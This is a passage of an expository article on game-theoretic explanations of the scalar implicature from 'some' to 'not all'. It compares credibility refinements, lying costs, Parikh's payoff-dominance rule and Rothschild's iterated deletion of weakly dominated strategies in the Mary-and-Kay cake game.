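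In the babbling equilibrium of version 1, a high-ability Sally gets 0 and a low-ability Sally gets 1. If Rayco believed the message "My ability is high", a high-ability Sally would get 2 and a low-ability Sally would get 0, so the message is credible and the equilibrium is not neologism-proof. In version 2, both would get 2 if Rayco believed the message, so it is not credible and the babbling equilibrium survives.

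The test can reject the equilibrium that conveys the most information. In another of Farrell and Rabin's games, Sally knows which of two tasks is the efficient one. She gets 2 if Rayco hires her for that task, 1 if it hires her for the other, and 3 if it hires her as a manager who chooses between them. In one equilibrium she reveals the efficient task and gets 2. But "I won't tell you" is true whichever task is efficient, and if Rayco takes it at face value, its best choice is to make her a manager. Sally would then get 3 instead of 2 in either case, so the message is credible and the revealing equilibrium fails the test.

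Suppose that Mary says "some" whatever she ate, and Kay always guesses that there is cake left. "All" is then a credible neologism, because Mary would gain from Kay believing it if she had finished the cake and lose if she had not. Van Rooij combines this result with the truth constraint to derive "not all". Without the constraint, though, neologism-proofness does not eliminate the permuted system. Mary already gets her highest payoff there whether or not she finished the cake, so she has no reason to try a new message. Lai and Lim describe this as a general limitation: Farrell's test gives literal meaning a role only in messages that players do not send, while the language they do use stays arbitrary. Farrell also notes that in some games no equilibrium passes the test.

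Streb's *Meaningful Talk* addresses the problem of arbitrary language by requiring that any information the hearer gets come through the literal meaning of the message. This rules out equilibria like the permuted system. Taken strictly, it may also rule out the implicature, because the "not all" that Kay infers from "some" is not part of its literal meaning.

Lai and Lim tested Farrell's condition in the laboratory. In both games, senders got 20 if the receiver identified their type and an average of 30 if the receiver stayed uninformed. In one game both types preferred an uninformed receiver, and in the other only one type did. A message meaning "I am one of the two types" is therefore credible in the first game but not in the second. Subjects played the revealing equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof, and receivers seemed to understand when senders had a reason to depart from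 it. When the messages were meaningless symbols, groups of subjects differed more from one another. Even then, a new symbol upset established communication less often in the game where Farrell's condition predicted that communication would be stable. These results suggest that people weigh literal meaning against a speaker's motives, at least when the two sides want different things, but the experiments did not test implicatures.

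**Rabin's credible messages.** Matthew Rabin, in *Communication between rational agents* (1990), dropped the requirement that the players be in equilibrium. In Franke's reconstruction, a credible message must meet two conditions. First, if the hearer takes the message literally, every type for which it is true must get her best possible outcome. Second, the hearer's best response must stay the same when he allows for other types who might send the message to mislead him. Rabin's players send and believe credible messages, and they work out everything else by reasoning about each other's rationality.

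"Some" fails the first part because a Mary who finished the cake does not want Kay to think some is left. "All" passes the first part, but Franke finds that it fails the second when the two types are equally likely. A literal Kay then has no reason to prefer either guess after "some", so a Mary who left some cake cannot be sure that "some" will serve her better than "all". Kay must therefore allow that this type might also say "all", and on hearing it she could find the two types equally likely. Since neither message is credible, Rabin's method places no restriction on what the players do.

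This changes if Kay's prior probability that Mary left some cake is 0.7. A literal Kay who hears "some" now guesses that there is cake left, so a Mary who did leave some strictly prefers saying "some" to saying "all". "All" is therefore credible, and a Mary who finished the cake will use it. Kay can then infer from "some" that Mary didn't finish the cake, which is the implicature. "Some" doesn't have to be credible itself, but the result depends on Kay's prior.

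**Stalnaker's version.** Farrell compares what a speaker gains from a message with what she would get in the equilibrium. Franke, following Steven Matthews and colleagues, gives a game where this is the wrong comparison. Each of two types of speaker gets 4 if the hearer acts as if he knows her type, 3 if he mistakes her for the other type, and 1 if he plays safe, as he does when he learns nothing. Each type would rather be mistaken for the other than have the hearer play safe, so neither type's message is credible by Farrell's standard. But each type does best if the hearer believes the truth, so there seems to be no obstacle to communication.

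The philosopher Robert Stalnaker (2006) compares messages with each other instead. In the definitions that Franke quotes, a message is prima facie rational for a speaker if having it believed is worth at least as much to her as sending any alternative. It is credible if it is prima facie rational for at least one type and true of every such type. By this standard, both messages in the last game are credible, and so are "some" and "all" in the cake game with a prior of 0.7. If Kay takes both words literally, Mary does best with "some" when she left some cake and with "all" when she finished it, and what she says is true in either case.

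But when hearers believe a credible message, other speakers can gain a reason to send it falsely. Franke illustrates this with a game that has three equally likely types and the messages "1 or 2", "2 or 3" and "1 or 3". If the hearer takes the messages literally, type 1 does best with the first, type 2 with the second and type 3 with the third. Each type's message is true, so all three messages are credible. Once the hearer realises that only type 1 sends "1 or 2", he does better to switch to the response that suits type 1 exactly. Type 3 likes that response best of all, so she now wants to send "1 or 2", which is false. Franke therefore counts a message as credible only if no speaker, at any step of the players' reasoning, would use it falsely.

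### A cost of lying, or a slight preference for truth

The remaining method lets Mary send a message that is not true of her type, but lowers her payoff by an amount c whenever she does. Franke thinks this is more realistic than making lies impossible, since liars risk social and legal penalties.

How large the cost must be depends on how much a lie can gain. In the permuted system, if Mary left some cake, she says "all", which is false, but Kay understands her, so Mary gets 1 − c. If she said "some" instead, Kay would guess that the cake was gone, and Mary would get 0. She therefore has a reason to leave the system only if c is greater than 1. With so high a cost, as Franke observes, the method yields much the same predictions as the truth constraint. A smaller cost does not remove the permuted system, but it does remove the equilibrium in which Mary says "all" whatever she ate and Kay ignores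 her, because if Mary left some cake, she incurs the cost of a lie that gains her nothing.

Streb distinguishes two versions of the idea in the economics literature. Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani (2007) lower the speaker's payoff when she misrepresents what she knows, an approach Kartik pursued in later work on lying costs (2009). Stefano Demichelis and Jörgen Weibull (2008) instead give players a lexicographic preference for honesty, meaning that a player compares ordinary payoffs first and considers honesty only when they are equal. In the cake game, this has the same effect as an infinitesimal lying cost, so Mary lies if she gains anything by it and otherwise tells the truth.

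Even a slight preference for truth can affect whether a message is credible. Suppose Kay thinks that Mary probably finished the cake and gives "some but not all" a prior of only 0.3. If Kay takes "some" and "all" literally, she will guess "all" after hearing either. Mary then gets 0 whatever she says if she left some of the cake. In that case, saying "all" is prima facie rational for Mary by Stalnaker's definition, even though it is false, so "all" is no longer credible. A preference for truth breaks the tie in favour of "some" and makes "all" credible again. Franke adds the same assumption to some versions of his model.

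Some evidence suggests that people have a preference of this kind. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less, and to question each other's statements less, than game theory suggests they should. Lai and Lim describe this "over-communication" or "lying aversion" as a robust finding of experiments on communication. The finding supports a positive c, but whether c outweighs the gain from a lie depends on the situation.

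### The four methods compared

| | What it assumes | Can a speaker lie? | Are the players fully rational? | What it leaves to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth constraint | Speakers can send only messages that are true of their type | No | Yes | Why a Mary who finished the cake would say "all" when "some" is also true |
| Literal starting point | Players first imagine a partner who speaks or listens literally | Yes | No, they reason from behaviour they do not expect a rational partner to show | Why reasoning starts there, and how far it goes |
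| Credibility | Hearers believe a message if the speaker's interests give her no reason to fake it | Yes, but hearers discount messages that are worth faking | Yes, with an added rule about what to believe | Which definition of credibility is right, and how "some" comes to convey more than it means |
| Cost of lying or preference for truth | False messages lower the speaker's payoff, or lose to true ones in a tie | Yes, if the gain is large enough | Yes, with an added motive | How large the cost is, and why Mary would choose "all" over "some" when both are true |

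Theorists can also combine these methods. Van Rooij adds a test of credibility to the truth constraint, and Rothschild notes that Franke's step-by-step reasoning could start inside a game that already excludes false messages. He thinks this change would make no essential difference in the cake case, since Mary and Kay want the same thing and can get it by telling the truth. They still have a problem if Mary finished the cake, because she then has two true sentences to choose from. If she expects Kay to guess "some but not all" whichever she uses, she gains nothing by choosing "all".

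## Why equilibrium alone does not yield "not all"

If Mary finished the cake, she can truthfully say "some" or "all", but only "all" reveals that she ate everything. When Kay thinks that Mary probably left some cake, Mary must say "all" in equilibrium if she finished it. When Kay thinks that Mary probably finished it, there is also an equilibrium in which Mary always says "some" and Kay takes her to have eaten everything.

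### The some/all game

Let p be the prior probability that Mary ate some but not all of the cake, and 1 − p the probability that she finished it. The payoffs are still 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Under the truth constraint, Mary has two pure strategies, which differ only in what she says if she finished the cake. Kay still has four. The values for p = 0.3 are in parentheses.

| | Kay takes "some" as some but not all, "all" as all | Kay always guesses some but not all | Kay takes "some" as all, "all" as some but not all | Kay always guesses all |
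|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary says "some" if she left some, "all" if she finished it | 1 | p (0.3) | 0 | 1 − p (0.7) |
| Mary always says "some" | p (0.3) | p (0.3) | 1 − p (0.7) | 1 − p (0.7) |

Rothschild builds this game in the draft on The Grice Club. The third entry in the bottom row is 0 there, which must be a mistake. If Mary always says "some", Kay's plan for "all" is never used, so the entry has to equal the one to its right, 1 − p.

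The top-left pair consists of the Gricean strategies. Its payoff is 1 whatever p is, and no pair has a higher payoff, so neither player can gain by changing strategy.

### An equilibrium in which "some" conveys "all"

Suppose Mary rarely leaves any cake, so p = 0.3. Mary always says "some", and Kay concludes that Mary finished the cake whatever she says. If Mary finished it, Kay guesses correctly, and Mary could not do better by saying "all". If Mary left some, Kay guesses wrong, but Mary has nothing else true to say.

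Kay learns nothing from "some", because Mary always says it. Kay's credence that there is cake left stays at 0.3, so her best guess is that there is none. If Mary unexpectedly said "all", Kay would know that Mary had finished the cake, and Kay's plan already includes the right response. The two strategies therefore form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, with a value of 0.7. In this pooling equilibrium, Kay hears "I ate some of the cake" and still believes that Mary ate all of it.

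Mary does not have to say "some" every time. Suppose that when she has finished the cake, she tosses a coin to choose between "some" and "all". When Kay hears "some", her credence that there is cake left is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or about 0.46, so she still guesses that Mary ate everything. Kay keeps guessing this as long as Mary says "all" no more than four times in seven when she has finished the cake. Rothschild mentions equilibria of this kind in a footnote and calls them babbling equilibria.

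The pooling equilibrium exists only if p is at most one half. If Mary always says "some", Kay's credence that Mary finished the cake stays at 1 − p, so guessing "all" is best for Kay only if 1 − p is at least p. When p = 0.7, Kay would guess that there was cake left. If Mary had finished the cake, she would then do better to say "all", which Kay cannot misunderstand. The only perfect Bayesian equilibrium in this case is therefore the Gricean one.

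So equilibrium does yield "not all" when p is above one half, but the ordinary inference does not seem to depend on p in this way. If a friend who nearly always finishes the cake says that she ate some of it, people still infer that she left some, though they may be surprised.

### The Intuitive Criterion

One might hope to remove the pooling equilibrium with Cho and Kreps's refinement of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, known as the Intuitive Criterion. Van Rooij explains it with the notion of an equilibrium-dominated message. A message m is equilibrium-dominated for type t if

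U\*(t) > maxₐ U(t, m, a),

where U\*(t) is what t gets in the equilibrium and the right-hand side is the most she could get by sending m, however the hearer responded. The criterion requires a hearer who receives m to give such a type a probability of zero.

Van Rooij uses the criterion for a different sort of implicature. In an example of Grice's, a reviewer writes that a singer produced sounds closely matching the score of "Home Sweet Home" instead of writing that she sang it, and readers conclude that she sang badly. With the numbers from van Rooij's general version, normal singing has a probability of 3/4 and the extra words reduce the reviewer's payoff by 0.2. In one equilibrium, reviewers never use the extra words and readers always assume normal singing.

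If the singing was normal, the reviewer gets 1 in this equilibrium and would get at most 0.8 with the longer description. If it was bad, she gets 0 and could get 0.8. Under the criterion, a reader who sees the longer description must therefore conclude that the singing was bad. A reviewer who heard bad singing then has a reason to use the longer description, so the equilibrium fails.

The same test does not rule out the pooling equilibrium in the cake game. Only a Mary who finished the cake can send the unused message, "all". She already gets 1 and could get at most 1 by sending it, so the message is not equilibrium-dominated. Changing Kay's belief about "all" would not help either, because she already interprets it correctly. Her mistake is about "some", which Mary does use, so Bayes' rule already fixes Kay's belief about it at 0.3. If Mary tosses a coin to choose between the words, both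 are in use, and the criterion does not apply.

### Parikh's rule: play the equilibrium that pays best

Prashant Parikh's solution is to add a rule that speakers and hearers always settle on the equilibrium with the highest expected utility, called the Pareto-Nash equilibrium. *Game-Theoretic Approaches to Pragmatics* (Benz and Stevens, 2018) illustrates it with Parikh's sentence "Every 10 minutes, a man gets mugged in New York". The sentence could mean that the victims differ or that the same man is mugged each time. Suppose that the first meaning has a probability of 0.95 and that expressing either meaning unambiguously reduces utility by 0.1.

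The game has two equilibria. In one, the speaker uses the ambiguous sentence for the usual meaning and a longer one for the unlucky man, and her payoff is 0.995. In the other, she uses the ambiguous sentence for the unlucky man, and her payoff is 0.905. Parikh's rule selects the first, which matches how people understand the sentence.

In the cake game, Parikh's rule selects the Gricean strategies, since their payoff is 1 and the pooling equilibrium's is 0.7. Benz (2009) proves in *Outline of the Foundations for a Theory of Implicatures* that a pair of strategies is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium if every message the speaker sends leads the hearer to an act that is best given what the speaker knows. For any p, the Gricean strategies meet this condition, so the rule selects them. But the rule still needs the truth constraint to exclude the permuted system, which has the same payoff.

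Rothschild accepts that the rule is attractive when the difference in payoffs is large. If two players can coordinate on an outcome worth 1,000 to each or one worth 1, they will surely aim for the first. But he doubts that a small difference would guide them in the same way, since each player mainly wants to do whatever the other does. In the cake game, the payoff difference between the Gricean and pooling equilibria is p, so it shrinks as Mary becomes more likely to finish the cake.

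The difference can be even smaller in the version that Benz and Stevens use, where the speaker can also say "some but not all" at a cost of 0.1. Suppose Mary says "some" if she finished the cake and "some but not all" if she did not, and Kay understands her. This is an equilibrium for every value of p. When p = 0.3, Mary gets 0.97, compared with 1 in the Gricean equilibrium, and Kay gets 1 in both. A difference of 0.03 hardly seems enough to explain why "some" does not convey "all".

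Rothschild allows that a higher payoff can make an equilibrium salient, so that each player expects the other to choose it. But he thinks "they play it because it is salient" does not satisfactorily explain why the strategy is rational. Van Rooij also finds Parikh's rule "somewhat ad hoc".

The rule also makes wrong predictions in other cases. In an example from Benz and Stevens, John regularly sees two doctors, A and B, and sees A more often. A speaker tells a hearer that John has a doctor's appointment at four and would like a lift home afterwards. Since naming the doctor takes a little effort, the equilibrium with the highest payoff is one where the speaker names the doctor only if it is B, and the hearer drives to A's practice when she hears no name. A real hearer would ask which doctor John was seeing.

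Parikh's defender can reply that the problem lies in the game, which does not let the hearer ask for clarification. Benz and Stevens add that option and assume that speakers occasionally make mistakes. Asking is then better than guessing, and speakers do better to be explicit from the start. But the same reasoning implies that Kay should ask Mary whether there is any cake left instead of inferring it. Benz and Stevens avoid this result by treating "some" as a shortened form of "some but not all", which a speaker who means "all" would never produce. This recovers the implicature but assumes the behaviour that needs explaining.

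The best defence of the rule is that Mary and Kay have identical interests and no reason to accept a payoff below 1. Mary also takes no risk by saying "all" when she finished the cake, since this can never mislead Kay if Kay knows the truth constraint. But this second argument concerns Mary's options, and it would hold even if the resulting equilibrium did not have the highest payoff.

### Van Rooij's test for unused messages

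Van Rooij combines the truth constraint with the requirement that an equilibrium be neologism-proof, meaning roughly that nobody could gain by sending an unused message that the hearer has good reason to believe. He states the result for p above one half. In that case the unused "all" is such a message, so the pooling equilibrium is not neologism-proof.

For these values of p, however, perfect Bayesian equilibrium already excludes pooling, as long as both players know that Mary cannot say "all" falsely. When p is one half or less, equilibrium does not exclude pooling, and neither does the test. If Mary finished the cake, she already gets a payoff of 1 in the pooling equilibrium, so she gains nothing by switching to "all", and the equilibrium is neologism-proof.

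One possible reply is that Farrell assumed a language rich enough to express any message. If Mary could also say "some but not all", that message would undo the pooling equilibrium. If she left some cake, her payoff would rise from 0 to 1 if Kay believed the message. If she finished the cake, she would lose by sending it, so Kay can believe it. But the richer language also allows the equilibrium in which Mary says "some but not all" if she left some cake and "some" if she finished it. If extra words don't reduce payoffs, the payoff in this equilibrium is 1, nobody can gain from any new message, and "some" again conveys "all".

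Rothschild's complaint about the flexibility of game theory also applies to refinements, so finding one that favours the Gricean strategies shows little about whether those strategies are rational. Van Rooij can fairly answer that he did not invent his requirements for this purpose, since one comes from economics and the other from Grice. The limit on p is a more serious problem for his account than the charge of arbitrariness.

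### Changing what counts as success

A second derivation in Van Rooij's paper does produce a unique Nash equilibrium. One, two or three boys came to a party, with equal probability, and the speaker can say "one", "two" or "three", each meaning "at least" that many. The hearer responds with a set of possibilities. Both players get 1 divided by the size of the set if it contains the true number, and 0 otherwise, so a precise correct answer scores higher than a vague one. In that equilibrium, each word conveys the exact number.

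But van Rooij gives the hearer only six strategies, which allow "one" to mean exactly one, one or two, or any number, but never exactly three. If the hearer could take "one" to mean exactly three, the pooling problem from the game with fewer words would return as a second equilibrium. The speaker would say "two" if two boys came and "one" otherwise, the hearer would take "one" to mean exactly three, and they would succeed two times out of three.

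Partial credit does help in the cake game, though, because the pooling equilibrium exists only if Kay has to make an all-or-nothing guess. Suppose that Kay makes no guess, and that both players' payoff is her credence in the truth. If Mary always says "some" and p = 0.3, she gets 0.7 when she has finished the cake, but she could get 1 by saying "all". She would gain by saying "all" for any p between 0 and 1, because she always says "some" when she has left some cake, so only "all" can make Kay certain that the cake is gone.

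This may be the best way to defend the equilibrium approach, since Kay often just wants to know how much Mary ate. But Rothschild argues that a good account should not depend on a particular payoff structure. Kay might have only two options, such as buying another cake or not, and "some" would still suggest that cake was left.

### A uniqueness result

*Explaining Quantity Implicatures* (de Jager and van Rooij, 2007) extends the idea of partial credit to speakers who may not know the whole truth. In its main example, the speaker answers the question of who went to the party with names joined by "and" and "or". A speaker's type is her state of knowledge, such as knowing that John went but not whether Mary did. The hearer responds to each sentence with a set of such states. If the set contains the speaker's actual state, both players receive a payoff equal to that state's probability within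 the set. Otherwise, both receive a large penalty. The speaker must know that what she says is true.

The authors then assume that the speaker is inexpert, meaning that every possible state of knowledge has a substantial probability. They show that a Gricean way of interpreting sentences belongs to a strict Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the only best reply to the other's. On this interpretation, a speaker who says "John or Mary went" knows that at least one of them did but not which, and does not know that both did.

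The game also has many other equilibria, some of which de Jager and van Rooij call "decidedly pathological-looking". They exclude these with two conditions on the hearer:

- **Faithfulness:** the hearer must always allow for a speaker who knows exactly what the sentence literally says and nothing more. After "John went", for example, the speaker may know that John went and know nothing about Mary.
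- **Convexity:** if the hearer allows for two states of knowledge, one more precise than the other, she must also allow for every state in between.

Under these conditions, only the Gricean interpretation can be part of a strict equilibrium with a truthful speaker. Van Rooij and de Jager (2012) give the same result in the journal version.

The theorem does not cover Mary and Kay because it assumes an inexpert speaker. Mary knows how much cake she ate, so the probability that she doesn't know whether she finished it is almost zero. The theorem also concerns only the weaker inference, that the speaker does not know the stronger sentence to be true. For an expert speaker, de Jager and van Rooij show that the stronger reading, "not all", is stable once people use it, but they do not show that it is the only stable reading.

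Rothschild says such results depend on substantive assumptions about the structure of the games. He does not find them robust enough to show that people generally draw scalar implicatures because the Gricean strategies are the only Nash equilibrium.

De Jager and van Rooij defend Faithfulness and Convexity as natural constraints on any language. They think it would be misleading to speak of a sentence's literal meaning if hearers never considered that a speaker might mean just that. Convexity makes interpretations easier to describe, learn and remember, and similar constraints appear elsewhere in semantics. These are good reasons to expect real languages to satisfy both conditions. But Faithfulness rules out hearers taking "some" to mean only "all", so it cannot explain why they don't.

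### Equilibrium as the result of long practice

Rothschild also raises the more basic objection that the definition of equilibrium does not explain why two people who have never coordinated should expect each other to play an equilibrium. This objection applies even when p is above one half and the Gricean equilibrium is the only one.

A defender can reply that people reach an equilibrium through repeated use rather than by reasoning about each conversation. De Jager and van Rooij point out that a strict Nash equilibrium is evolutionarily stable, which means roughly that a few people with different habits cannot displace it. Van Rooij cites a similar result by the economist Karl Wärneryd (1993), who found that an equilibrium in games of this kind is evolutionarily stable only if different types send different messages.

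The pooling equilibrium at p = 0.3 is not stable in this sense. In a population that plays it, people who say "all" when they have finished the cake do just as well as those who say "some", so the habit can spread. If speakers who had finished the cake came to say "all" more than four times in seven, hearers would do better to take "some" to mean that there was cake left, and the population would move to the Gricean strategies.

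This may well explain why languages have settled on the Gricean pattern. But Rothschild leaves evolutionary accounts aside because he wants to reconstruct an inference that speakers and hearers can make for themselves. If Kay still thinks there is only a 0.3 chance that any cake is left, she should conclude "not all" from "some" only if she is more than 57 per cent confident that Mary would have said "all" had she finished it. Equilibrium alone gives her no reason to be that confident.

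## Rothschild's solution: deleting weakly dominated strategies

If Mary finished the cake and says "all", Kay has every reason to understand her, since Mary can say it only if it is true. If Mary says "some" instead, Kay may or may not understand that she finished it. So Mary can see, without knowing how Kay will interpret "some", that saying "all" cannot leave her worse off and may leave her better off. If Kay can see this too, she can be confident that Mary would have said "all" if she had finished the cake. Rothschild builds his account of scalar implicature on this argument, which game theorists call reasoning by weak dominance.

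### Strict and weak dominance

One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. With Rothschild's numbers, a player whose opponent cooperates gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, and a player whose opponent defects gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating, so a player can choose it without any opinion about the opponent.

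Weak dominance asks for less. A strategy s weakly dominates s′ if

U(s, r) ≥ U(s′, r) for every strategy r of the other player, and U(s, r) > U(s′, r) for at least one r.

Catonini and De Vito's *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility* (2023) gives the full definition, in which s may also be a mixed strategy. A strategy is admissible if no strategy weakly dominates it.

The difference between strict and weak dominance matters most when players move in turn. In Rothschild's earlier example, player 2's threat to answer R with *c* doesn't lower player 2's payoff if player 1 chooses L, so no plan strictly dominates it. But a plan that differs only in answering R with *d* does equally well after L and better after R, so it weakly dominates the threat.

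Players can also take account of each other's deletions. Suppose player 1 chooses between A and B and player 2 between C and D:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| B | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |

Player 1 has no dominant choice, because B is better against C and A is better against D. But for player 2, D strictly dominates C. If player 1 knows that player 2 is rational, player 1 can cross out C, which leaves A as the better choice. Iterated weak dominance repeatedly deletes weakly dominated strategies in the same way.

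### Three rounds in the cake game

Under the truth constraint, Mary can either follow the Gricean plan or always say "some", and Kay still has four plans. Deleting weakly dominated strategies takes three rounds.

1. Kay deletes both plans in which she hears "all" and guesses that there is cake left. Only a Mary who finished the cake can say "all", so that guess is never right. It does no harm if Mary never says "all", which is why the dominance is weak.
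2. Mary deletes the plan of always saying "some". If she finished the cake, "all" now gives her 1 for certain, while "some" gives her 1 or 0 depending on how Kay takes it.
3. Kay deletes the plan of always guessing that the cake is gone. A Mary who finished the cake now says "all", so "some" can come only from a Mary who left some.

After the first round, the game looks like this, with p again the prior probability that Mary left some cake:

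| | Kay takes "some" as some but not all | Kay takes "some" as all |
|---|---|---|
| Mary says "some" if she left some, "all" if she finished it | 1 | 1 − p |
| Mary always says "some" | p | 1 − p |

Only the Gricean strategies survive, for every p strictly between 0 and 1. At p = 0.3, the pooling equilibrium in which "some" conveys "all" is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but Mary's strategy in it does not survive the second round. If p is one half or more, Kay can already delete the plan of always guessing "all" in the first round, which only shortens the argument.

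Mary's choice depends on the first round, which is easy to overlook because nobody expects Kay to misunderstand "all". If Kay might swap the interpretations of "some" and "all", Mary could do better by saying "some" when she has finished the cake. The misprinted payoff of 0 in the draft on The Grice Club hides this, because it would let Mary delete the pooling plan immediately.

Unlike the textbook derivation, deletion also gives Mary a reason to choose "all" that does not rest on its literal strength. She needs to know only that "all" conveys the whole truth, since no sentence can convey more than that. When Mary says "some" instead, Kay infers "not all", and the argument does not assume this inference in advance.

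Rothschild notes that the result holds whether Kay makes an all-or-nothing guess or both players' payoffs rise with her credence in the truth. It also holds if a third player, "nature", chooses how much Mary ate, so that Kay cannot average over the possibilities. In that case the last round uses weak dominance, since always guessing "all" does no worse when nature has Mary finish the cake.

### Longer scales and other implicatures

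Suppose Mary ate all of the cake, most but not all of it, or some but not most of it. She can say "all", "most" or "some" whenever the word is true, so she can say "some" in all three cases and "most" in two.

Equilibrium works less well here than with two words, because a non-Gricean equilibrium exists for every prior. In it, Mary says "most" if she ate everything and "some" otherwise. Kay takes "most" to mean all, and "some" to mean whichever of the other two amounts is likelier. If Mary ate everything, Kay already understands her. If she ate most of the cake, she gains nothing by saying "most", because Kay would think she ate it all.

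Deletion removes this equilibrium in five rounds:

| Round | Player | What the player deletes | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kay | Taking "all" to mean anything but all, or "most" to mean less than most | These guesses are never right |
| 2 | Mary | Saying "most" or "some" if she ate everything | Kay is sure to understand "all" |
| 3 | Kay | Taking "most" or "some" to mean all | Mary would have said "all" |
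| 4 | Mary | Saying "some" if she ate most | Kay is now sure to understand "most" |
| 5 | Kay | Taking "some" to mean most | Mary would have said "most" |

Rothschild observes that the reasoning extends to any finite scale. Each further word adds two rounds, so n words take up to 2n − 1. If between one and ten guests came to a party, and each number word literally means "at least" that many, a hearer may need nineteen rounds to conclude that "one" means exactly one. This is somewhat at odds with Rothschild's aim of reconstructing an inference that speakers and hearers can make for themselves. The best reply is probably that a hearer can see the pattern after the first few rounds and need not work through the rest.

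The method also handles an example of Grice's that involves no scale. A driver asks where to buy petrol, and a passer-by mentions a station down the road, which suggests that the station is open. In Rothschild's model, both get 2 if the driver goes to an open station, 0 if the driver goes to a closed one, and 1 if the driver carries on. A passer-by who knows that the station is closed gets 1 by not mentioning it, and 1 or 0 by mentioning it, depending on whether the driver goes there. Silence weakly dominates mentioning it, so the driver can conclude that a station the passer-by mentions is open. The truth constraint plays no part, since there is a station down the road whether or not it is open. Rothschild puts little weight on this example because such conversations are open-ended, and it is hard to say whether this is the right way to model them.

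### The same procedure without literal meaning

Without the truth constraint, Mary can say either word whatever she ate, as in Lewis's game. Franke found that with p = 0.7, rationality alone excludes only Kay's plan of always guessing "all". Weak dominance excludes nothing more. If Mary thinks Kay is equally likely to read the two words in the English way or the reverse way, all four of her plans have the same expected payoff, so none dominates another. Both mirror-image signalling systems survive, as do the strategies of the pooling equilibrium.

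Signalling systems always survive deletion because they are strict Nash equilibria. While one strategy of such a pair remains in the game, nothing can weakly dominate the other, so neither can be deleted first. Deletion therefore cannot select the English system over its mirror image. The truth constraint rules out the mirror image before deletion starts, because it prevents Mary from saying "all" when she left some cake.

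Pooling equilibria are not strict, so deleting weakly dominated strategies can remove them, provided that some strategy is weakly dominated to begin with. In the cake game, the literal meaning of "all" makes deletion possible because it lets Kay interpret that word without knowing Mary's strategy. The literal meaning of "some" is compatible with "all", so if Mary ate all of the cake, she can truthfully use either word. If "some" literally excluded "all", only one word would be true, and Kay would have nothing to infer beyond its literal meaning.

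### Why avoid a strategy that may cost nothing?

Playing a strictly dominated strategy is hard to defend, but playing a weakly dominated one can be reasonable. If Mary is certain that Kay will take "some" to mean that the cake is gone, "some" and "all" serve her equally well. Weakly dominated strategies can therefore be part of a Nash equilibrium, and even of a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

Bicchieri and Schulte (1996), in *Common Reasoning About Admissibility*, identify the missing premise as strict coherence, the requirement that each player give positive probability to every strategy of the other player. This is exactly the premise needed because, as the economist David Pearce proved, a strategy is admissible if and only if it is a best reply to some belief that rules out none of the opponent's strategies. In Mary's case, any doubt about how Kay will interpret "some" is enough to make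 "all" the better choice, as long as "all" takes no more effort to say. For example, if there is one chance in a thousand that Kay will take "some" to mean "not all", and Kay is sure to understand "all", then saying "all" instead of "some" raises Mary's expected payoff by 0.001.

Iteration makes the premise harder to state. In the second round, Mary relies on Kay not to misread "all", but strict coherence requires her to give that misreading some probability. Open-mindedness therefore seems to conflict with knowledge of the other player's rationality. Halpern and Pass (2019), in *A Conceptually Well-Founded Characterization of Iterated Admissibility*, discuss a related worry raised by Larry Samuelson, that in later rounds players no longer consider possible the strategies that justified their choices in earlier ones.

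In the cake game, these difficulties turn out to be mild. Suppose that Mary finished the cake, and consider two of Kay's plans. Kay might read both words in the Gricean way, or she might read both backwards. Under her other two plans she makes the same guess whatever she hears, so Mary's choice of word makes no difference. The expected gain from saying "all" instead of "some" is therefore

P(Kay reads both words in the Gricean way) − P(Kay reads both words backwards).

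Mary only has to think the backwards reading less likely than the Gricean one. Samuelson's worry also matters little here, because the strategies that justify the deletions survive. Kay drops her misreadings of "all" because Mary might use the word, and Mary drops pooling because Kay might take "some" to mean "not all".

### The order of deletion

With strict dominance, the order in which players delete strategies does not matter. With weak dominance it can, as another of Rothschild's examples shows:

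| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Middle | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

For player 1, Top strictly dominates both Middle and Bottom. If player 1 deletes Middle first, Left weakly dominates Right for player 2, and the players end up at Top and Left. If player 1 deletes Bottom first, Right weakly dominates Left, and they end up at Top and Right. If player 1 deletes both at once, player 2 has no reason to prefer either column. So, as Rothschild says, showing that some chain of deletions leads to a pair of strategies does not show that rational players should choose that pair.

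Rothschild relies on results by Rochet (1980) and by Marx and Swinkels (1997), who found that the order of deletion does not affect the payoffs in a restricted class of games. Games with identical payoffs belong to this class. The example suggests why. Once player 1 has settled on Top, player 2 gets 3 from either column, but player 1 gets 2 from one and 3 from the other. Player 2 is therefore indifferent to a choice that matters to player 1, which cannot happen when their payoffs are always the same.

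Iterated admissibility also avoids the problem by deleting every weakly dominated strategy of both players at each round. Bicchieri and Schulte defend this version as the one that captures reasoning the players have in common. They also prove that, in finite games where players forget nothing, reasoning about whole plans and reasoning about moves at each point in the game lead to the same strategies, if players judge each plan only at points it allows the game to reach. Rothschild runs the deletion both ways in the cake game, where every order of deletion ends with the Gricean strategies.

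### What players must believe about each other

Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, in *Admissibility in Games* (2008), showed how players can be open-minded and still trust each other's rationality. Their players hold a list of beliefs in order of priority, and use a later belief only to break a tie left by the earlier ones. Mary's first belief might be that Kay will always guess that the cake is gone, so the two words are equally good. Her second might be that Kay will take "some" to mean "not all", which makes "all" the better choice. She thinks the second possibility is infinitely less likely than the first, but not impossible.

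*Iterated Regret Minimization* (2008) explains the idea with infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. If someone gives an event the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 at successive levels of the list, the combined probability is 1/2 + ε/3 + ε²/4, where ε is an infinitesimal. On this approach, players eliminate a strategy only by moving it so far down the list that it cannot outweigh anything above it.

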